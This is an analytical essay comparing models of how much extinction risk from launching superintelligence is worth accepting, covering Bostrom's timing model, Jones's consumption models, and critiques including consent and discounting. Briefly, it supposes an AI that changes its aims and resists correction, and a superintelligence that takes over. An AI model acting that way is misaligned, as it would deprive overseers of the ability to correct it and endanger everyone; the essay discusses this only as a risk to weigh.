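Bostrom's figure of ten million years holds only if humanity becomes very safe. Suppose instead that every century, forever, carries a 1% chance of extinction. Humanity would then last about 10,000 years on average, and removing one percentage point of this century's risk would be worth only about 100 years of delay. To expect humanity to last a billion years, one has to believe that the average risk will fall to around one in a billion per year. So someone who thinks the danger is high now but will pass has much more reason to accept delay than someone who thinks it will always be high.

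Nobody can check such a belief. Tarsney discusses the general problem that people are less able to predict the effects of their actions the further in the future those effects are. Preventing extinction is less vulnerable to this problem than most attempts to influence the far future, because extinction is permanent. But most of the expected benefit would disappear if humanity died out from another cause a century later.

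Total utilitarians also add up value across time, so that a future twice as long is twice as good. Someone might reasonably think that extra lives matter less once trillions of people have lived. This wouldn't make speed more important relative to survival, because delay would take a year off the end of the future, where it would be worth least. But it would make the whole future less important relative to people alive today. The earlier illustration, with 800 billion future people, gives a rough idea of the effect. If extinction would mean 808 billion lives lost in all, a year's delay that lost 620,000 lives would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 1.3 million to save more lives than it lost. That threshold is much higher than one in a billion, but far lower than 1 in 13,000.

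The argument also assumes that future lives will be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because a civilization able to colonize the stars could surely give its members at least tolerable lives. But it might not do so, especially if a tyrant controlled it or if most of its inhabitants were animals or machines without rights. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the future will be as bad as the hoped-for one is good. The future's expected value and the expected loss from delaying it both fall by half, so the break-even figures stay the same. If the chance is above 50%, the future is bad on average, and both preventing extinction and reaching that future sooner do harm.

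These calculations matter little to someone who doesn't count people who may never exist. Bostrom accepts that such a person has to weigh the risk of extinction against the near certainty that people now alive will die of old age if technology comes too late. He considered the question from this perspective again in 2026.

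## How much extinction risk could be worth taking for people alive today?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people already alive, leaving out future generations. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, most within a few decades.

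Bostrom thinks building AI is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette. In Russian roulette, which opponents of AI often compare it to, a healthy person risks death for nothing. A patient with severe coronary disease is far more likely to die on the operating table than on any ordinary day, but if he refuses the operation, the small daily risks add up and will probably kill him within months. A successful operation would give him many years in better health. His decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long he would live with and without it, and whether a better surgeon will be available later.

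### Now or never

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. (Global life expectancy is about 73, and the median person is a little over 30.) Suppose also that superintelligence would lead to medicine that reverses ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Now let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it today gives people more expected years than never launching it if

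(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, taking the average from 40 to 60, the risk cut-off is 33%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ be the hazard rate, or yearly chance of dying, without superintelligence, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. When a hazard rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

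*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

| Life expectancy after success | Cut-off if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

These cut-offs apply only to a choice between now and never. A patient might accept a 50% chance of dying in surgery if the only alternative were no surgery, but still be foolish to take that chance if waiting a month for a better surgeon would lower it to 10%.

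### When waiting pays

Suppose the risk is 20%, and people are considering a delay of one year. In this model 2.5% of them will die during the year. Each of those people would have had an 80% chance of a 1,400-year life, so the delay costs 2.5% × 80%, or 2%, of a long life per person. Against that, everyone gets some ordinary life before the launch, but one year is worth only 0.07% of a long life. Each percentage point by which safety research lowers the risk is worth 1% of a long life. Waiting therefore pays if the risk falls by more than about 1.9 points during the year. If *P* is the current risk, the rule is to wait as long as

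yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Since *m*₁ is tiny, the right-hand side is roughly the yearly chance of dying times the chance of success. At a 50% risk, it is about 1.2 percentage points, because people who die during the delay miss only a 50% chance of success.

Bostrom assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. If it removes 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18% in the first year and to 16.2% in the second. Each year's reduction is smaller than the last, so at some point it is too small to justify waiting another year. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated from the rule above, is the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch.

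| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Waiting stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If safety research is very fast, it is soon done and the delay is short, while if it is very slow, people gain so little by waiting that they should usually launch at once.

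If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, an immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises the average to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone still alive.

### Impatience and better lives

In those figures, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one today. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The best delay also gets longer. With a starting risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of it each year, the delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50% and research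 that removes only 1% of it each year, the delay rises from zero to 29 years.

The prospect of better lives after superintelligence is a reason to wait less. If life would be twice as good as now, the 2.6-year delay disappears. But even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk that fell by a tenth each year should wait, because a better future also makes it more important to survive to reach it. If the gain in quality is large enough, discounting favors a shorter delay instead of a longer one, since impatient people want their better lives to start soon.

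Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years lose value as people have more of them, much as extra money does. When he sets this effect at the strength he considers typical, the best delay in one case rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

### Why pause at the end?

So far the model assumes that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the real system rather than guess at its design, and the system may help them. He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for perhaps another year, then to slow as researchers run out of easy problems.

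An example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the risk will be 20% when the system first exists, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before that point, half of it in the first year afterwards, and 10% a year from then on. Pausing for a year once the system exists lowers the risk by ten points, to 10%, when a fall of about two points would be enough to justify the wait. A second year would remove only one more point, so in this model people should launch after the first. Developing the system a year more slowly would reduce the initial risk to 19%, which the pause would then halve to 9.5%, so the extra year would lower the final risk by only half a point.

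In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system *faster* than people otherwise would and then pause for between a few months and a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another reason to keep the pause short is that nearly superintelligent systems may make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

The plan to rush ahead and pause later depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, imagines critics comparing it to catching a falling knife, since it fails if people act too early or too late. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead to pause, but Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A company following the plan might find its lead too short for the pause.

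Nobody will know the true risk when deciding whether to launch, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. The risk starts at one of seven equally likely values between 1% and 99%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. One pass would lower it to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. People should therefore launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

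Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that such tests exist. They think a dangerous system could pass every test, and that each pass would make people more confident when they should be afraid. The model gives the value of a good test without establishing that anyone knows how to make one.

### Who has the least to lose?

How long to wait also depends on a person's current chance of dying. If the extinction risk is 20%, a man with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept a year's delay only if it lowers that risk by nearly eight percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes for everyone after superintelligence. If she cares only about how long she will live, she loses nothing by waiting, and any reduction in the risk justifies another year's delay.

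People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose than those whose lives are going well. Many philosophers and policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and Bostrom argues that anyone who does so should want superintelligence sooner. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, because their lives are shorter. He therefore rejects the objection that their youth means they can wait.

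One possible objection is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would favour much longer delays, because a failed launch would deprive the young of a normal lifespan, while a successful one would give the old little of value. Bostrom thinks the view is plausible only because old age now brings pain, illness and the loss of friends, which he expects superintelligence to prevent. Even now, old people value their lives more than others suppose. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

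The argument from priority for the worst off assumes that they would get the treatment. If only a tenth of humanity received 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years, and launching now would still beat never launching at any extinction risk below 77%. But nine people out of ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. If the poor were likely to be among the nine, giving them priority would be a reason against launching. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but leaves questions of distribution out of the paper.

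### How a pause could backfire

Even a delay of the right length might do harm if people carried it out badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause might come too early and seem pointless, making people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If people ignored calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, they might stop believing later warnings. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. AI development might also continue in secret, or in countries that take less care. If a government exempted national security work, its armed forces might take over AI development, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

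An international agreement to pause AI development would tempt countries to cheat and give them reasons to accuse each other of cheating. Even campaigning for one could intensify the race by drawing attention to how valuable the technology is. Enforcement might require a system of control that pushed the world towards totalitarianism, which Peter Thiel also fears. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead when it ended, leaving people no chance to get used to the stages in between.

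Some of the dangers of a pause are social. It could cause a recession and make people fight harder over what was left. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers. During the pause, the world would still face the dangers of existing AI, as well as other dangers that better AI could reduce.

Finally, a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. It could happen even if everyone were consistent. The people in charge will probably be neither very old nor very sick, so they will have good reasons of their own to wait, and so will their successors. (The waiting rule doesn't itself lead to endless delay, because once the risk has fallen far enough, further waiting stops paying.)

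Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these harms is, so the list can't show that pausing is a bad idea. He also grants that calls for a pause may do good even if they fail, for example by attracting money for safety research. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries most of the dangers of bad regulation and militarisation. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would prevent development from moving elsewhere, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent. If American and Chinese companies were about equally advanced, the two governments might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

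### Are the numbers right?

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption, and it holds only if superintelligence defeats ageing and people everywhere get the treatment. Bostrom has admitted to readers that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

The now-or-never cut-off stays high even if a successful launch is unlikely to lead to 1,400-year lives. If there were a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60, the average would be 194 years and the cut-off 79%. This is because the model gives the thousandth extra year as much weight as the first, so a small chance of an enormous lifespan accounts for most of the average. With 3% discounting, by contrast, replacing 1,400 years with a billion would raise the cut-off only from about 44% to 45%.

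The model's death rate matters more for the length of the delay. People have an average of 40 years left, but far fewer than 2.5% die each year because most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people a year. At that rate, the waiting rule requires a year's delay at a risk of 20% to lower the risk by only about half a percentage point, not two. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly ten years, even after accounting for the rising death rate of people now alive as they age.

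The argument for pausing late still holds after this correction. In the earlier example, where research halves the risk during the first year of the pause, slower development beforehand is still barely worth it. But the pause itself should last about five years rather than one, which is far longer than any company's lead.

Scott Alexander expects a good, unhurried safety team to reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. If that took five years, the risk would fall by an average of four points a year, enough to justify the delay at either death rate.

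Better medicine would also favour waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that doctors will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Launching superintelligence in 50 years might then make sense, because fewer people would die during the whole delay than now die in ten years. But when his model includes an even larger fall in death rates, the best pauses become only moderately longer, partly because he discounts later years at 3% and partly because safety research progresses fastest at the start of the pause. At a lower discount rate, people should sometimes wait much longer.

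Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. When readers objected to this, he replied that progress against ageing had been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late. Readers also asked about preserving the brains of people who die during the delay, in case later technology can revive them. If that worked, delay would cause far fewer permanent deaths. He thought existing methods might be good enough, but doubted that many people would use them.

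The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, which makes a launch look better. But the survivors' lives might be worse than death, especially if the machine, or the people who controlled it, could keep them alive for centuries. A 1% chance of 1,400 dreadful years would cancel out the same chance of 1,400 years that were as good as the others were bad.

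### A gamble or a massacre?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his formulas can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. So a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent, in the model, to the certain death of 97% of people. In that second case, about eight billion people would die at once, and the remaining 246 million would live for 1,400 years. By this measure the outcome would be an improvement, because the survivors' lives would add up to about 344 billion years, slightly more than the 328 billion that everyone together could expect without superintelligence.

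Almost nobody would agree to a massacre that only 3% of people survived, and a reader of the paper argued that a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction is even worse. Survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Anyone who cares at all about what happens after her own death should therefore prefer the massacre, horrible as it is.

Bostrom replied that his first model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same. The lottery would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, and people who care about equality may object to that even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

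The point about equality is fair. The point about letting technology advance is weaker, because a company that launched a system it believed had a 97% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than letting something happen. The problem remains at lower risks. Launching at a 19% risk, as people should in one of the cases above, is equivalent in the model to the certain death of about 1.6 billion people.

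### Consent and the people left out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

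A ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A woman with terminal cancer might gladly take the risk, and a majority that voted to wait would take away her only chance. Still, most people can change their minds after a delay but nobody can undo extinction, which seems a good reason to require broader agreement for a launch than for another year of waiting.

Häggström also complains that the paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He guesses that an average person offered a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of human extinction would think the question mad, though people might answer differently if they believed the offer was real. He is right that many people want things that a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as for humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom suggests that people's concern for others may roughly cancel out, since the young care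 about their grandparents just as the old care about their grandchildren, but this covers only concern for people already alive.

The omission is deliberate. The title of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* limits the paper to "existing people", and Bostrom says in the preamble that other important factors would affect the best date all things considered. He had planned to include future generations, but put this off to later work that "might never get done". Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the paper reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

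Bostrom has told critics that he didn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care much less about future people than about its voters and still regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

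"Astronomical Waste" implies that a total utilitarian would wait up to ten million years to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. In the new model, people alive today should wait about six months for the same gain when the risk is 20%, or about two years if the model uses actual death rates. Even a modest concern for later generations changes the recommended launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own lifespans would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

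## How does the declining value of wealth change the answer?

Bostrom's 97% cut-off comes from counting years of life. Accelerationists also promise wealth, and extra wealth is worth less to people the more they already have. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. His answers range from about 2% to 95%, and much of the difference comes from one number, γ (gamma).

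### What γ measures

γ says how fast extra consumption loses value. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar does her only 1/2^γ as much good. At γ = 0 every dollar is worth the same to everyone. At γ = 1 the extra dollar does the richer person half as much good, and at γ = 2 a quarter.

The woman in the coin toss had a γ of 1, because every doubling of income did her the same amount of good. A toss between $90,000 and $10,000 a year was worth as much to her as a certain $30,000. With a γ of 2, it would be worth only $18,000. She would then refuse the toss even if heads paid an infinite income, because it would be worth only $20,000 to her, half of what she already earns.

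Infinite income can't tempt her because, at γ = 2, each doubling of income adds half as much utility as the one before. If the first doubling adds half a unit, the second adds a quarter and the third an eighth, so the total gain never exceeds one unit. Utility has such a ceiling only when γ is above 1.

Jones writes the utility of a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

or, when γ is exactly 1, as ū + log c. Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, with today's American average counted as 1. The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, since Jones gives death a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so ū is the ceiling.

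To choose ū, Jones needs to know what a year of life is worth. American estimates value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. If that person has 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. The table shows what this implies for the utility of one year at different levels of wealth.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
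| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, then, infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is for an average American now.

### When to switch the machine off

In Jones's first model, an AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* for as long as people run it, but each year they run it, there is a chance δ (delta) that it kills everyone. People must decide how long to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that they get all the growth and face all the risk at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

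Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by *g* × *c*. Each unit of that is worth u′(c), the good done by a little extra consumption. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c), the whole value of being alive. So people should keep going as long as

δ × u(c) < g × u′(c) × c

which is the same as

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) < g ÷ δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today. When γ is 1 or more, it rises as people get richer, because another year's worth of goods matters less to people who already have plenty. People should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth *g* ÷ δ years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate affect the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel.

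Jones takes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk as his main example. This makes *g* ÷ δ equal to 10, so people should stop when the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten. With γ = 1, that value is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4 and consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years of 1% risk is about 67%. So people with a γ of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

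With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. People should run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g* ÷ δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever their γ. In this example, the same is true for any yearly risk above about 1.7%.

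Below the limit, a safer AI can lead people to take more total risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.5%, people with γ = 1 should run the AI for 140 years, which brings the total risk to 50%. People with γ = 2 should run the same AI for 11 years, for a total risk of about 5%.

Jones assumes that the economy grows only while the AI is in use, which overstates the benefit of using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years of use. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and γ just above 1, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and the chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%.

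Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In the cases he tries, all with 30% growth from AI, the pause raises welfare only when γ is low. Someone with a high γ would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a small cut in the yearly risk helps them little, while the delay postpones the growth. He originally found that a pause of any length was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made him miss other cases where a pause was worthwhile.

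### Infinite wealth or longer life?

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. The extinction risk comes all at once, and if people survive, the benefits last forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Successful AI either raises growth to 10% or produces a "singularity", which here means that everyone's consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

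Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year, including people not yet born. He gives later welfare less weight, at a rate that comes to 1% a year after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching the AI is still better than not launching it.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
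|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the row for γ = 2, infinite wealth adds little. In the units of the earlier table, the future without AI is worth 325 for each person now alive. Growth at 10% raises this to 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. Launching for infinite consumption is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above 325 ÷ 350, or about 92.9%, which puts the cut-off for risk at 7.1%. People would get most of the 350 without AI, because they are already close to the ceiling and ordinary growth would bring them closer. Jones has said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*.

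Longer life makes a much bigger difference. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the future is worth 458 and the cut-off is 29%. Nearly all of this comes from longer life, since halving the death rate without any extra growth would give a cut-off of about 26%. Wealth can raise the value of a year from 6 to 7 at most, but an extra year of life adds another 6 or 7. Jones explains that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live.

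At the other extreme, when γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any gamble short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust a low γ when the promised gains are enormous. Most estimates of γ based on people's behaviour are above 1.

### Caring more about the future

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. When he lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It falls because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more, and people in the distant future would be rich even without AI. As the discounting disappears, the cut-off falls to zero.

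If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from about 30% to 91%. Jones gives later years less weight, which falls at a yearly rate equal to the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. In his main example, this rate is 2% without AI and 1.5% with it, so a benefit that continues forever is worth 50 times its annual value without AI and 67 times with it. With less discounting, the rates fall to 0.55% and 0.05%, and the multiples rise to about 180 and 2,000.

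The 91% depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so that when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster per year forever. After 10,000 years, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ times as many people as otherwise. That is no more possible than 10,000 years of economic growth at 2%.

Jones uses another example to show that his point doesn't depend on this. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan, the population settles at twice its old size. A total utilitarian who doesn't discount should then accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. This is more believable, though 50% still seems a very high risk to accept for longer lives.

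The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, thinks it odd that an AI able to double lifespans would leave birth rates unchanged. When harsimony lets AI raise population growth directly, the cut-off rises linearly until it reaches 100%. If AI raises population growth from 1% a year to 2%, the cut-off is 52%. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the cut-off falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value declines. So someone who has chosen a γ for wealth must still decide how much value to place on additional people.

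### Why Bostrom's cut-off is so much higher

Jones and Bostrom agree about how to value longer lives, even though Jones's cut-offs for γ = 2 look incompatible with Bostrom's 97%. In Jones's undiscounted example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom compares 40 years with 1,400, which is 35 times as long, so the same calculation gives 1 − 1/35, or 97%.

So part of the gap is due to the size of the assumed gain in life expectancy. If successful AI raised life expectancy to 1,400 years in Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cut-off would rise from 29% to about 50%. Discounting is the main reason it would not rise further. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 93 undiscounted years, and one of 100 years is worth 50.

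The γ's also apply to different things. Bostrom's 97% uses no γ, because it counts every year equally. When he later works out how long to wait, he uses a γ of 0.26, but applies it to years of healthy life. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between dying now and living twice as long. With a γ of 0.26 they would be right to refuse, and someone with 40 years left should accept the toss only if winning gave them about 102 years instead of 80. Yet even this γ lowers the cut-off for a 1,400-year life only from 97% to 93%.

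A person can consistently have a γ of 2 for money and 0.26 for years of life. A billionaire has little use for another million dollars, but may want another year as much as anyone does.

Bostrom and Jones disagree about how good those years could be. Bostrom considers the possibility that life after superintelligence would be twice or even ten times as good as now. At γ = 2, Jones's formula allows an improvement of one sixth, because it counts only consumption. Freedom from pain or loneliness might improve life by more than that. The ceiling could also rise as people invent things that nobody can buy today, an objection Houlden takes from the economist Philip Trammell. A thousand years ago, the richest person alive couldn't have bought antibiotics. If AI made consumption infinite and also raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cut-off at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 19%.

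### How much is a year of life worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, recommend far more caution than Jones. They suppose that AI takes over running the economy and raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. With a 3% discount rate and γ = 1.5, a value they consider realistic, people should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. The maximum is 45% at γ = 1 and about 1 in 87,000 at γ = 2.

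Jones gets 7.1% at γ = 2 even for infinite consumption. The difference comes mainly from how utility is scaled. Jones starts from the monetary value of Americans' lives, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to stay alive. Their cut-offs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If so, people with a γ of 1.5 are already within half a percent of the utility ceiling and have almost nothing to gain from getting richer.

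It also follows that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At average American consumption, that is $17 million. This is hard to believe, since many people take dangerous jobs for modestly higher pay. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption and their other assumptions stay the same, the cut-off at γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. At γ = 1, their scaling makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's figure, and their cut-offs are high like his.

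So γ alone doesn't determine how cautious people should be. Two people can agree that γ is 1.5 and still have cut-offs that differ by a factor of more than fifty, because they disagree about how good life already is.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that come later. An AI might start out with good aims, then change or meet new circumstances, and resist correction. They calculate that people should still go ahead even if extinction were certain to follow the AI's takeover, as long as it came at least 196 years later. This is the same result as the 0.28%, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 has about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. Few people who would refuse a 0.3% chance of extinction today would agree to certain extinction in two hundred years, which is a good reason to doubt that welfare should be discounted at 3%.

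They admit another limitation, which also applies to Jones. In these formulas, γ describes both how people feel about risk and how willing they are to have less now and more later. But someone could be very cautious about risk and not mind much when she gets her income, and her caution needn't come from the declining value of wealth.

### Made-up risks and unequal gains

Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model are "completely made up". His second model avoids this problem by giving a cut-off for acceptable risk, which readers can compare with their own estimates. With γ = 2, the medians of 5% and 10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would both be above the cut-off if AI brought only 10% growth, but below it if AI also halved the death rate. For someone who accepts these assumptions, the decision depends much more on AI's effect on medicine than on its effect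 on GDP.

Jones also assumes that everyone has the same consumption. If AI instead made one person in ten infinitely rich, while everybody else carried on with ordinary growth, the cut-off at γ = 2 would fall from 7.1% to less than 0.8%. If everybody else's consumption also became permanently 10% lower than it would have been, their losses would cancel out the gains of the infinitely rich, and no risk would be worth taking. Accelerationists who rely on the promise of abundance therefore need to show that nearly everyone would share in it.

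Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. With 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, that person should want the AI to run for about five years, while the average American shouldn't want to start it.

But the formula fails for much poorer people. At γ = 2, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and the formula implies that they would be better off dead. Nearly all of them would disagree, so the model is not a usable guide to how much risk would be worth taking on their behalf.

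Finally, Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, as Bostrom's formula does, though he acknowledges that many people feel the two are different. Growiec and Prettner, like the reader who objected to Bostrom's formula, point out that survivors can have children. For anyone who thinks this matters, every cut-off in the tables should be lower, but the models don't determine by how much.

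### Paying to lower the risk

So far, the choice has been between accepting the risk and avoiding it, but people might also be able to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what reducing the risk would be worth to people now alive. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones has two kinds of disaster in mind: somebody might use AI to design a deadly virus, or a superintelligence might wipe people out, perhaps without intending any harm.

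Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as great. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

How much people should spend depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and at most half of that risk is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the avoidable part. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

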